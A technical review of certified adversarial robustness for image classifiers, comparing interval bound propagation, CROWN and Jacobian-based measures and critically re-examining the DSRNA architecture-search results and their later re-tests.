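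However, CROWN is not always tighter than IBP. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with IBP at ε = 0.3, IBP failed to certify 10.7% of the test images and CROWN failed to certify 65.3%. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, traced this to the choice of α. They proved that IBP is the special case of CROWN in which both bounding lines are constants. With α = 1, CROWN's lower line drops below zero on the left of the interval, where IBP's constant line stays at zero. With α = 0 for every unstable unit, CROWN is never looser than IBP, but it can still be looser than CROWN with its usual rule for choosing α. On Network B, it certifies radii only up to 1, compared with 1.25 for the usual rule.

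### What each bound costs

Most of the computation in full CROWN goes into finding the intervals [l, u] for every hidden unit. CROWN finds them by treating each hidden layer in turn as the output and working backwards. A hidden layer may have thousands of units, while the output has only one per class. CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, takes the hidden intervals from IBP and runs the backward composition only once, from the output.

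The table gives approximate computational requirements for a network with L layers of n units and K classes. The work column follows Zhang and colleagues' analysis, and the times are Lyu and colleagues' averages for verifying one MNIST image on a single graphics card.

| Bound | Work, in ordinary forward passes | Main memory use | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | about 2 | two numbers per unit | 0.006 |
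| CROWN-IBP | about K + 2 | K coefficients per unit | 0.011 |
| Full CROWN | on the order of L × n | a matrix between pairs of layers | 0.25 |

The gap widens quickly with size. Between two layers of 32,768 units each (32 channels of 32 by 32 pixels), a full matrix has about a billion entries and takes over 4 gigabytes. Lyu and colleagues found that CROWN needed more than 12 gigabytes to verify one CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer convolutional network. For a larger network, they had to move the computation off the graphics card, and one image then took about half an hour. Their compromise, linear bound propagation, carries linear bounds forward one layer at a time and took 0.027 seconds on the MNIST network. Exact verification can be slower still. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per test image before falling back on a relaxation.

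IBP takes relatively little computation. If the clean loss stays in the objective, an IBP training step does roughly three times the matrix arithmetic of ordinary training. Hoffman and colleagues' Jacobian penalty at most roughly doubled training time, and seven-step adversarial training does about eight times the work of ordinary training. De Palma and colleagues reduced the computation further with ForwAbs, which replaces the IBP loss with a proxy that takes a single network evaluation but is not a bound. The usual contrast between a fast Jacobian penalty and a slow certificate therefore fits full linear relaxation much better than it fits IBP.

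### Why looser bounds often train better

A tighter bound is closer to the worst loss, so the extra computation it requires might improve training. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested this with five relaxations. To measure tightness, they took a fixed, ordinarily trained MNIST network, plotted the share of images certified at each perturbation budget, and computed the area under the curve. They then trained a convolutional network with each relaxation and certified it with the same one, at ε = 0.3.

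| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

DeepZ is a linear relaxation that bounds each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. hBox treats linear layers exactly but uses IBP's constant bounds for unstable ReLUs. Across four image datasets, no tighter relaxation consistently beat IBP, although CROWN-IBP was slightly ahead in one case.

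Every hBox bound is at least as tight as the corresponding IBP bound, so hBox certifies a network on every image where IBP does. A perfect optimiser using hBox could therefore never reach a lower certified accuracy than one using IBP. Since hBox did worse in practice, gradient descent must be finding worse weights, and the explanation has to involve the shape of the loss as well as its tightness. Jovanović and colleagues proposed two properties to explain this, continuity and sensitivity.

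Their example of a discontinuity needs just one unit. The output is ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x ranges from −1 to 1 and w is the weight to be learned. For w between 0 and 1, the true minimum of the output is 1, and IBP gives this value. CROWN also gives 1 when w is slightly below zero. When w is slightly above zero, u exceeds |l|, so CROWN switches its lower line from α = 0 to α = 1 and its bound drops from 1 to w, which is almost 0. The gradient there points toward larger w, even though a tiny decrease would restore the bound to 1. A large network has many units that can cause such jumps. The hBox bound also jumps when an unstable unit becomes active, while the IBP and DeepZ bounds are always continuous.

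Sensitivity measures how complicated the bound becomes as the weights change. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by δ along the gradient and measure the degree of the polynomial, or ratio of polynomials, that describes the output bound as a function of δ. For IBP and hBox the degree is 1. For CROWN and DeepZ, the slopes of the bounding lines depend on the weights and multiply from layer to layer. With three linear layers of 100 units, the degree can reach 60,000 in the worst case. A function of high degree can have many poor local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck. Every relaxation except IBP has at least one of the two problems.

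The five relaxations differ in several ways, so the table alone cannot isolate the effect of continuity. A more controlled experiment in the same paper loosened IBP. One version widened every interval by a constant, while others widened it by an amount that rose and dropped in a sawtooth. The sawtooth versions had different numbers of jumps but about the same average looseness. With a maximum widening of 2, the constant version reached 73.4% certified accuracy on MNIST. The sawtooth with the fewest jumps, which is tighter than the constant version, reached 78.3%. Accuracy fell to 68.0% with a hundred times as many jumps and to 11.3%, about the level of guessing, with a thousand times as many. When the widening was tiny, the jumps made no difference. Discontinuity can therefore ruin training, but the harm depends on the size of the jumps.

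The tighter relaxations are hard to repair. Jovanović and colleagues tried a range of modified bounding lines and found that removing the jumps usually made the bound looser or more sensitive. None of the modified relaxations outperformed IBP.

Another remedy keeps the bound unchanged and smooths the loss. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) replace the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to them. They prove that this average is continuous and that its local optima are less sharp. In their comparison, training with ordinary gradients gave 91.2% certified accuracy with IBP and 90.0% with DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN. Smoothing raised DeepPoly to 91.9% and lowered IBP to 90.5%. This reversal is good evidence for the explanation based on continuity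 and sensitivity, but the practical gain over plain IBP is only 0.7 percentage points. The amount of smoothing also needs tuning, because too little left the bad local minimum in place and too much flattened the loss.

Zhang and colleagues had suggested another cause, that linear relaxation regularises too strongly at large budgets. They found that the weights of a network trained with one such method stopped growing as ε rose, while those of a CROWN-IBP network kept growing. The two explanations could both be partly right. Because the IBP bound is very loose early in training, and training with it alone often diverges, Zhang and colleagues started with the tighter CROWN-IBP bound and gradually shifted to the IBP bound. Gowal and colleagues stabilised IBP by raising ε slowly from zero and starting with the clean loss alone.

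### How IBP training changes the network

IBP's success still needs explaining, given how loose it is on an ordinary network. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, studied networks without ReLUs, where the true output ranges are easy to compute. For weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$ and the same half-width ε on every input, the half-widths of the outputs are

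$$\text{true: } \; |W_L \cdots W_1| \, \varepsilon \mathbf{1} \qquad\qquad \text{IBP: } \; |W_L| \cdots |W_1| \, \varepsilon \mathbf{1}$$

where **1** is a vector of ones. The true range allows positive and negative paths through the network to cancel before the absolute value, and IBP does not. Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the two half-widths the tightness. When all units are active, it is 1 for Network A, where nothing cancels, and 0 for Network B, where everything does.

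Freshly initialised networks are much closer to Network B. For a two-layer network with random weights, the ratio falls as the inverse square root of the hidden layer's width and is about 0.056 at a width of 500. The ratio also falls exponentially with depth. An architecture search that scored barely trained networks by their IBP bounds could therefore favour shallow designs regardless of their true robustness.

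IBP training tightens the bounds by changing the weights so that intervals lose little precision as they pass through the network. Mao and colleagues proved, under conditions on how quickly the two products change, that the IBP part of the loss pushes the ratio up. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, IBP training at large perturbation budgets raised the ratio to 0.98, while training on PGD attacks barely changed it.

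Tight IBP bounds limit a network's flexibility. For IBP to be exact in a two-layer linear network, all paths from a given input to a given output must have the same sign. If the network has d inputs and d outputs and all paths are nonzero, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined matrix can be chosen freely, or 19 of 100 when d is 10. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, an IBP-trained network had a tightness of 0.80 and a clean accuracy of 63.0%, compared with 0.001 and 81.2% for the same architecture trained on PGD attacks. Lyu and colleagues observed that most hidden units in an IBP-trained network output zero throughout the allowed set, which blocks perturbations but leaves fewer units to represent the input.

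### Certificates from the Jacobian over a region

A limit on the Jacobian over a whole region also gives a certificate, as in Sokolić and colleagues' bound for ℓ2 changes. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a version for any ℓp norm and any continuously differentiable classifier. The change in a lead between x and x + δ is the average slope along the straight line joining them, multiplied by δ. Hölder's inequality limits this change to the size of δ times the average dual norm of the slope, and the average cannot exceed the maximum over a ball B(x, R) that contains the line. The prediction is therefore safe for every change smaller than

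$$\min\left\{ R, \; \min_{i \ne y} \frac{z_y(x) - z_i(x)}{\max_{x' \in B(x,R)} \|J_y(x') - J_i(x')\|_q} \right\}$$

for whichever R gives the largest value. The fraction is the first-order distance to the decision boundary with one alteration: the steepest slope anywhere in the ball replaces the slope at x. For a linear classifier the two slopes are equal and the certificate is exact.

The same argument works for ReLU networks, because a straight line crosses only finitely many kinks. For Network A it gives a radius of 0.125, as before. In Network B the gradient is zero when both units are active and (1, −1) when only the added unit is active. The largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient is therefore 2, and the certified radius is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

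| ℓ∞ radius certified | Network A, at (0.4, 0.4) | Network B, at the origin |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.225 | 0.375 |
| CROWN | 0.225 | 1.25 |
| Steepest slope in the region | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| True radius | 0.225 | unlimited |

IBP does better than the slope certificate on Network A because the slope certificate assumes the steepest slope all the way from x, although the first part of the path is flat. On Network B, the slope certificate does better because it accounts for cancellation between the units.

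These examples are small enough to find the steepest slope by inspection. Hein and Andriushchenko derived a computable upper bound on the steepest slope for networks with one hidden layer, and noted that the computation needed to extend their technique grows rapidly with more layers. Their local bounds gave guarantees up to eight times larger than those from a bound on the slope over all inputs. The paper also introduced the cross-Lipschitz penalty, which uses slopes only at the training images, so a low penalty does not certify robustness. The guarantee requires a separate computation over the ball around an image.

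*Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) brought a regional bound into the training of deeper networks. The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Huang and colleagues use IBP to find the ReLUs that stay at zero for every allowed change to a given image, and delete the corresponding rows and columns from the weight matrices before taking the norms. This can only lower the product. They then form worst-case logits by raising every rival class's logit by √2 εΛ, where ε is the ℓ2 budget and Λ is the resulting local bound, and train with cross-entropy on those logits.

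Deleting constant units does not recover the cancellations between those that remain. Neither unit of Network B is constant near the origin, so both remain, and the product of spectral norms is 2√2. This certifies an ℓ2 radius of only 0.53, although the true slope there is zero. The bound depends on training to be useful. When Huang and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 network already trained with a global bound, certified accuracy rose from 51.3% to 51.8%, but training with the local bound raised it to 54.3%.

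The extra computation comes from finding a spectral norm for every layer and every image. Huang and colleagues use power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until it lines up with the direction of greatest stretch. Stopping early underestimates the norm. With two iterations from a random start at each training step, the network learned to exploit the error, and its certified accuracy was 0.5%. Two iterations were enough when each image's vector carried over from the previous round of training, but this required storing all those vectors. For the final certificates, the iteration took an average of 137 steps to converge in one of the layers. Searching for the steepest slope by gradient ascent would not give a certificate, because it finds only a lower bound on the maximum slope, just as an attack finds only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

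Local linearity also links the two kinds of objective in networks trained with neither. De Palma and colleagues measured the IBP loss of networks trained only with adversarial attacks and found that it fell as the number of attack steps rose. They attribute this to multi-step attacks making the networks more nearly linear around each image, which tightens their interval bounds.

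## The direct comparison: one architecture search run with each objective

Hosseini and colleagues ran the same kind of architecture search twice, once with a certified bound as the robustness measure and once with a Jacobian norm. On CIFAR-10, the certified-bound search took ten times as much computation as the Jacobian search, and the architecture it chose was at most 0.96 percentage points more accurate under any attack they tried. When they cut the certified-bound search to roughly the same computation as the Jacobian search, it found the weaker architecture of the two.

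The paper appeared as a preprint in December 2020 and in a conference version in 2021. Only the conference version includes AutoAttack results and describes how the attacked networks were trained, so the figures below come from it unless stated otherwise.

### The search and its two robustness measures

Both searches chose from eight candidate operations of the same kinds as in DARTS. The four convolutions are separable, so they filter each channel on its own before mixing the channels. Their filters are 3×3 or 5×5, with or without gaps between the pixels they cover. A cell has two input nodes, three intermediate nodes and one output node. If each intermediate node keeps two inputs, as in DARTS, there are about 2.1 million possible cells.

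Hosseini and colleagues trained a search network of eight cells for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. They used half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to update the weights and the other half to update the architecture variables. They then stacked 20 copies of the chosen cell and trained this larger network from scratch for 600 epochs.

Both searches use a robustness weight γ of 0.01. As in the two-level objective given earlier, the robustness measure R is used to update only the architecture variables, not the network weights.

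For the certified measure, the method applies linear relaxation to each operation, using the bounding functions that *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) derived for convolutions, pooling and other common building blocks. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values by their mean and spread, is linear as long as these stay fixed. *CNN-Cert* fixes them at running averages from training. Hosseini and colleagues define them as statistics of the current batch. Altering an image would change those statistics, so their bounds hold only if the statistics are frozen.

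The architecture variables enter where a connection mixes its candidate operations. Let $s_o$ be the share of operation o in the mix, which is always positive, and let $L_o$ and $U_o$ be the bounds on its output. Then

$$\sum_o s_o L_o \;\le\; \bar{o}(x) \;\le\; \sum_o s_o U_o$$

The method repeats this step from node to node until it reaches the network's output. Hosseini and colleagues use the resulting lower bound as R.

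A lower bound on an output, taken literally, is a poor measure of robustness. Suppose a convolution's output lies between 2 and 6 and a pooling operation's lies between 1 and 1.2. An equal mix of the two lies between 1.5 and 3.6. Raising the convolution's share to 0.9 lifts the lower bound to 1.9, but it also widens the range to 1.9–5.52. Logits have the same problem. If the true class's logit lies between 3 and 5 and a rival's between 1 and 4, the true class's worst possible lead is −1. Adding 10 to both logits raises the true class's lower bound from 3 to 13 but leaves its worst possible lead at −1.

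Hosseini and colleagues introduce the measure differently, as a lower bound on the radius within which the prediction cannot change. Boopathy and colleagues do compute such a radius, by raising and lowering the budget ε to find the largest value at which the true class's lowest logit still exceeds the rival's highest. That radius is a distance in pixel values, while the bound on the output is measured in logits.

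One charitable reading reconciles the two. Suppose R is a lower bound $\underline{m}(\varepsilon, s)$ on the true class's lead, where s is one of the shares. The certified radius ρ is the budget at which this bound reaches zero, and differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{d\rho}{ds} = \frac{\partial \underline{m} / \partial s}{\left|\partial \underline{m} / \partial \varepsilon\right|} \quad \text{at } \varepsilon = \rho$$

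Any small change to the architecture that raises the bound on the lead near ε = ρ therefore also raises the radius. Hosseini and colleagues started ε at 0.03 and adjusted it during the search according to the gap between the upper and lower bounds, which would fit this reading. But the main text has no formula for computing R from the output bounds, so this reading remains a guess.

For the Jacobian measure, R is the negative of the average row norm derived earlier, multiplied by the budget. The search estimates R by random projection.

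The two measures have different scales, so using γ = 0.01 in both searches does not give robustness equal weight in each. The measures can even move in opposite directions. Halving every logit leaves the true robustness unchanged, but it improves the Jacobian measure and worsens the certified one by lowering a positive bound on the lead. The optimiser settings also differed. The certified-bound search used batches of 256 images and a learning rate of 0.1 for the weights, while the Jacobian search used batches of 128 and a rate of 0.025. The learning rate for the architecture variables was twice as high in the certified-bound search. Some of the difference in the results may therefore come from settings unrelated to the bound.

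### Accuracy with and without attacks

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for both searches and two baselines. The baselines are PC-DARTS-ADV, from *Stabilizing Differentiable Architecture Search via Perturbation-based Regularization* (Chen and Hsieh, 2020), and RobNet-free, from *When NAS Meets Robustness* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2020). All entries except the search cost are percentages of test images classified correctly.

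| CIFAR-10 | Certified-bound search | Jacobian search | PC-DARTS-ADV | RobNet-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97.42 | 97.50 | 97.51 | 82.79 |
| FGSM | 69.88 | 68.92 | 65.29 | 58.38 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 8/255 | 59.93 | 59.47 | 56.83 | 52.57 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 63.01 | 62.87 | 42.58 | 46.95 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 59.24 | 59.11 | 55.29 | 50.13 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ2, 1.0 | 61.87 | 62.09 | 40.57 | 46.33 |
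| Search cost, GPU-days | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | not given |

The certified-bound search leads under four of the five attacks, but its lead shrinks from 0.46 points under PGD to 0.13 under AutoAttack with the same norm and budget. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the Jacobian search does slightly worse because its first-order approximation is less exact. That may be right, but a difference this small could also come from the optimiser settings.

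Most of these gaps are larger than the scatter over the five runs that Hosseini and colleagues averaged. Under 100-step PGD, the standard deviations are 0.24 and 0.14 points. However, Hosseini and colleagues do not specify in the main text whether they repeated the search, the training or only the attack. Under 10-step PGD, the Jacobian architecture has a standard deviation of 0.02 points, or two of the 10,000 test images. That is very little for five separate searches, so they seem more likely to have repeated the attack or the training on one architecture. If so, the comparison covers only one architecture per method, and a gap of half a point could be due to chance.

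Hosseini and colleagues built a larger network from the cell found on CIFAR-10 and trained it on ImageNet, but ran new searches for MNIST. PGD and ℓ∞ AutoAttack had a budget of 2/255 on ImageNet and 0.3 on MNIST.

| | ImageNet, certified bound | ImageNet, Jacobian | MNIST, certified bound | MNIST, Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.84 | 75.88 | 99.21 | 99.36 |
| FGSM | 50.89 | 48.69 | 98.85 | 98.79 |
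| PGD, 100 steps | 45.39 | 43.79 | 97.34 | 96.82 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 43.64 | 43.17 | 94.02 | 95.37 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | 44.05 | 43.81 | 97.01 | 96.28 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ2 | 42.98 | 42.56 | 94.31 | 94.91 |

The certified bound's strongest result is on ImageNet, where its architecture leads by 1.60 points under PGD but 0.24 points under AutoAttack. On MNIST, the certified-bound architecture does better under the ℓ∞ attacks, while the Jacobian architecture leads under the ℓ2 attacks, by as much as 1.35 points under Carlini–Wagner. This may be because random projection estimates the Frobenius norm, which suits ℓ2 perturbations. The CIFAR-10 results under ℓ2 AutoAttack also fit this pattern, but the ImageNet results do not.

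The budgets make some of these rows hard to interpret. Hosseini and colleagues state that FGSM used 2/255 throughout, a quarter of the PGD budget on CIFAR-10, so the difference between the FGSM and PGD rows reflects both a weaker attack and a smaller budget. The FGSM row is also inconsistent, because its figure for RobNet-free is identical to the one Guo and colleagues published for an FGSM budget of 8/255. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no built-in budget, and Hosseini and colleagues specify only that it ran for 60 iterations. An accuracy of 63% could therefore mean that most images withstand changes up to some unstated size, or that the attack stopped too early.

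### The price of an extra point

In the preprint, Hosseini and colleagues gave the cost of the Jacobian search on CIFAR-10 as 0.4 GPU-days in the text but 1.0 in a table. The conference version has 0.4 in both places. The certified-bound search took 4.0 GPU-days in every version, so it needed an additional 3.6 GPU-days by the corrected figure or 3.0 by the older one. Dividing by the gain in accuracy gives a price per percentage point:

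| CIFAR-10 attack | Gain from the certified bound, points | GPU-days per point, if Jacobian took 0.4 | GPU-days per point, if Jacobian took 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.96 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0.46 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.14 | 25.7 | 21.4 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | 0.13 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ2 | −0.22 | no gain | no gain |

The discrepancy between the versions therefore makes little difference to the conclusion. The choice of attack matters far more, and the certified bound needs the most compute per point gained under the strongest ℓ∞ attack. On MNIST the searches took 1 and 0.2 GPU-days, so each point gained under PGD took about 1.5 GPU-days.

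These prices assume that the certified bound needs its full 4 GPU-days. Hosseini and colleagues also ran a shortened version, with batches of 64 images and early stopping, that took 0.5 GPU-days. They used it to show that their method beats the baselines at a similar cost, and it does. They did not compare it with their own Jacobian search, which is the more useful comparison for choosing between the two objectives:

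| CIFAR-10 | Certified bound, 0.5 GPU-days | Jacobian, 0.4 GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97.37 | 97.50 |
| FGSM | 65.94 | 68.92 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 57.82 | 59.47 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 62.35 | 62.87 |

The Jacobian search does better in every row here, leading by 1.65 points under PGD. The smaller batches may have hurt the certified-bound search, so a better-tuned short run might narrow the gap. But on the available evidence, the Jacobian measure is the better choice for a search limited to half a GPU-day.

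A third search added the two measures together and stopped early, after 0.6 GPU-days. Its architecture had the highest accuracy under every CIFAR-10 attack, including 60.71% under 100-step PGD and 59.83% under ℓ∞ AutoAttack. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to synergy between the measures, but stopping early might have helped by itself. If computing both measures took the usual time in each epoch, 0.6 GPU-days would cover only about seven of the usual 50 epochs, and Chen and Hsieh found that ordinary DARTS chooses worse architectures when a search runs too long. The search that used only the certified bound still did poorly when stopped early, but Hosseini and colleagues report no early-stopped Jacobian search, so it is hard to tell how much combining the measures contributed.

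### How the attacked networks were trained

The preprint did not explain how a network could classify 97% of clean images correctly and still resist PGD at 8/255 on 60% of them. In the conference version, Hosseini and colleagues explain that they used Jacobian regularisation to train both the networks from their own searches and Chen and Hsieh's architectures before attacking them. The RobNets were trained adversarially instead.

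Both main searches ended with weights trained under a Jacobian penalty, so the results compare two ways of choosing an architecture, followed by the same kind of training. No weights in this experiment were trained with a certified bound. The shared penalty may also have narrowed the gap between the two architectures, or favoured the one already selected for a small Jacobian.

The combination of clean and attacked accuracy still looks implausible for a single set of weights. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores networks with AutoAttack, lists about a hundred CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255. In April 2026 the highest clean accuracy among them was 95.23%. Three networks had accuracies under attack of 59.5% to 59.7%, almost the same as the DSRNA architectures, but their clean accuracies were 89.4% to 89.7%. All three use an architecture with about 36 million parameters, roughly ten times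 the DSRNA networks' 3.5 million.

A likely explanation is that the clean and attacked figures come from different weights. The evidence for this is strong for the baselines. Chen and Hsieh reported CIFAR-10 test errors of 2.61 ± 0.02% for SDARTS-ADV and 2.49 ± 0.04% for PC-DARTS-ADV, both after ordinary training. Hosseini and colleagues list clean accuracies of 97.39 ± 0.02% and 97.51 ± 0.04%, which are 100% minus those errors. Their clean ImageNet figures for these two architectures also match Chen and Hsieh's to within rounding. Networks trained with a Jacobian penalty would be very unlikely to reproduce all four figures.

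The evidence for the DSRNA architectures is indirect. If the attacked network had 97.42% clean accuracy, a single FGSM step of 2/255 would lower its accuracy by 27.5 points, while a hundred PGD steps with four times the budget would lower it by only ten points more. These results would make more sense if the attacked network's clean accuracy were well below 97%, or if FGSM had used a larger budget. Either way, the clean accuracy figures are weak evidence that the robustness came without a loss of accuracy.

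### What the baselines can show

Hosseini and colleagues present SDARTS-ADV and PC-DARTS-ADV as methods that make architectures robust through adversarial training. But the adversary in Chen and Hsieh's method never touches an image. It perturbs the shares of the operations while the network trains:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{\text{train}}(w, A + \delta)$$

Here A holds the shares, and ε grows from 0.03 to 0.3 over the search. The aim is to find weights that still work when the search ends by replacing its mixture with single operations. These baselines are therefore designed for clean accuracy, and their robustness to altered images is incidental.

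PC-DARTS-ADV is close to a control, though Hosseini and colleagues do not discuss it as one. It is an architecture of the same size, selected without regard to altered images and trained with the same type of penalty. Under 100-step PGD on CIFAR-10, the certified-bound search beats it by 3.1 points and the Jacobian search beats it by 2.6. Selecting for robustness thus appears to add about three points, and the Jacobian measure, which takes less computation, captures nearly all of that gain. An architectural effect of this size is plausible, since Guo and colleagues found a 5.1-point difference between RobNet-free and DenseNet-121, a standard human-designed network, after training both with the same adversarial recipe.

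The ℓ2 results are harder to believe. Both DSRNA architectures beat PC-DARTS-ADV by about 20 points under Carlini–Wagner and 21 under ℓ2 AutoAttack. Their scores are almost identical even though the two searches used quite different measures, which suggests that the gain comes from something the runs had in common. It could be the smaller cell, which has three intermediate nodes where Chen and Hsieh used four, or the strength of the Jacobian penalty in the final training, which the main text does not give for any of the networks. A random architecture trained in exactly the same way would have helped to separate these explanations, but Hosseini and colleagues did not report one.

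The RobNets differ from the DSRNA networks in even more ways. Guo and colleagues trained one large network containing many possible architectures, sampled 1,000 of them, and briefly retrained each on PGD examples. They used the patterns they found to choose representative designs, and explicitly did not try to select the best one. The RobNets' final training was also of a different kind, so we cannot conclude from their lower scores that the DSRNA search is better. Ou and colleagues later trained the DSRNA architecture adversarially, which allows a fairer comparison, discussed with the later tests in the next section.

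### The certificates

Hosseini and colleagues also computed certified radii for the architectures. On CIFAR-10, the average radius in the ℓ∞ norm is 0.0049 for the certified-bound search and 0.0048 for the Jacobian search, compared with 0.0040 for PC-DARTS-ADV. In the ℓ2 norm, the averages are 0.0412, 0.0409 and 0.0336, respectively.

A radius of 0.0049 is about 1.2/255, less than a sixth of the PGD budget of 8/255. The certificates therefore provide almost no support for the accuracy under attack at that budget, which is based on the attacks having failed. The certificates come from the same bounding method that the certified-bound search optimised, which should favour that search. Yet its advantage over the Jacobian search is only 0.0001, and because of rounding, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.0002. An independent verifier might rank the two architectures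 differently.

On MNIST, the two searches give nearly identical ℓ2 radii, 0.4288 and 0.4285, compared with 0.1765 for the baseline, PC-DARTS-ADV. This again suggests that something the two searches share, such as the final training, explains the gap.

It is unclear how the certified-bound search computed its bounds so quickly. Boopathy and colleagues needed an average of 15 seconds on a server processor to certify an image on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with five filters per layer. The computation in their method grows with the sixth power of the number of layers, so doubling the depth multiplies it by 64. The certified-bound search used a much larger network, yet it took 4 GPU-days for 50 passes over 25,000 validation images, or about 0.28 seconds per image, including the weight updates. A graphics card is faster than a server processor, but probably not by enough to explain the difference,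 so the search presumably composed its bounds in a faster and looser way or did not evaluate them on every image. The reported 4 GPU-days therefore applies to this implementation, and a search using the full method of Boopathy and colleagues would take far longer.

### Whether an explicit measure guarantees a robust architecture

Hosseini and colleagues argue that their searches are "guaranteed to obtain robust architectures" because they maximise robustness directly. A certificate does not provide that guarantee, because it applies to a network with particular weights, and an architecture does not specify weights. For example, replacing the weight of 4 in Network A with c leaves the architecture unchanged and makes the margin 1 − c·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). At the point (0.4, 0.4), the true ℓ∞ radius is then 0.225 for c = 4, 0.105 for c = 100, and unlimited for c = 0.

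Even with the weights held fixed, the measured robustness can disappear when the search turns its mixture of operations into a discrete design. Chen and Hsieh analysed this step for the ordinary validation loss. Let d be the change in the shares. At an optimum the loss has zero gradient with respect to the shares, so the first-order effect vanishes and the loss changes by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d$$

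where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The robustness measure lacks this protection. At an optimum of the combined objective L − γR, only the gradient of the whole expression is zero, which means that ∇L = γ∇R. To first order, R therefore changes by ∇L·d/γ. With γ = 0.01, a discretisation that lowers the validation loss by 0.01 to first order also lowers R by 1.

The ImageNet results contradict the claim more directly. Under 100-step PGD, PC-DARTS-ADV reached 46.59%, compared with 45.39% for the certified-bound architecture and 43.79% for the Jacobian one. The search for PC-DARTS-ADV used no image attack or robustness measure, yet the resulting architecture beat both architectures selected for robustness, although it did worse than both under AutoAttack.

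## Later tests of the searched architectures and of the Jacobian norm as a predictor

Hosseini and colleagues attacked networks they had trained themselves with a Jacobian penalty. Two other groups later adversarially trained a DSRNA architecture and its rivals, and reached opposite conclusions about whether it beats an architecture chosen without a robustness term. Other studies tested the Jacobian norm on thousands of architectures and found that it ranks their robustness well under weak attacks but poorly under strong ones. If the final network will be adversarially trained, clean accuracy seems to be an excellent predictor of its robustness.

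### Two re-tests with opposite results

Ou and colleagues trained the architecture from their search, DSARA, for 200 epochs on seven-step PGD examples at 8/255, and they report training its competitors the same way. Among those competitors, the DSRNA network reached 80.93% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, 49.11% under 20-step PGD and 44.87% under AutoAttack. P-DARTS, a refinement of DARTS that selects only for clean accuracy, did better on all three, with 48.52% under AutoAttack.

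Qian, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Network Architecture Search via Feature Distortion Restraining*, trained with the same attack and budget but for 600 epochs and with larger batches. In their results, DSRNA beats P-DARTS by 11.6 points under AutoAttack.

| CIFAR-10, % correct | Clean, Ou and colleagues | AutoAttack, Ou and colleagues | Clean, Qian and colleagues | AutoAttack, Qian and colleagues |
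|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSRNA | 80.93 | 44.87 | 80.98 | 48.85 |
| P-DARTS | 85.37 | 48.52 | 82.65 | 37.22 |
| DARTS | 85.17 | 46.79 | 83.75 | 39.98 |
| RobNet-free | 85.00 | 48.56 | 83.98 | 48.06 |
| RACL | 83.97 | 48.59 | 83.62 | 47.64 |
| AdvRush | 85.59 | 49.28 | 84.57 | 48.29 |
| ResNet-18 | 84.09 | 43.22 | 82.63 | 43.43 |

RACL and AdvRush also search for robust architectures. RACL is designed to keep the network's Lipschitz constant small, and AdvRush penalises the curvature of the loss.

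Most of the reversal comes from P-DARTS, whose accuracy under AutoAttack differs by 11.3 points between the two tests. DARTS differs by 6.8 points, and RobNet-free, RACL and AdvRush each differ by one point or less. The length of training could be the reason. Adversarially trained networks often overfit when trained too long, so their accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. Some architectures may be more prone to this than others. Neither paper tests this explanation. The 11.3-point difference for P-DARTS is about three times the 3.65-point gap between P-DARTS and DSRNA in Ou and colleagues' results.

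It is also doubtful that every row in Ou and colleagues' table comes from a single round of training. *Robust Neural Architecture Search* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists clean, FGSM and PGD accuracies for P-DARTS and four other baselines that match Ou and colleagues' to two decimals. Separate training runs would almost never produce fifteen identical numbers, so at least one of the papers probably took these rows from elsewhere. If Ou and colleagues did, their P-DARTS and DSRNA networks may have been trained differently after all. Qian and colleagues' table shares fewer numbers with Zhu and colleagues', with the same FGSM accuracies for DARTS and P-DARTS after ordinary training but different results after adversarial training. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (Ou, Feng and Sun, 2024) repeats Ou and colleagues' DSRNA and P-DARTS rows, so it is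 not a third test.

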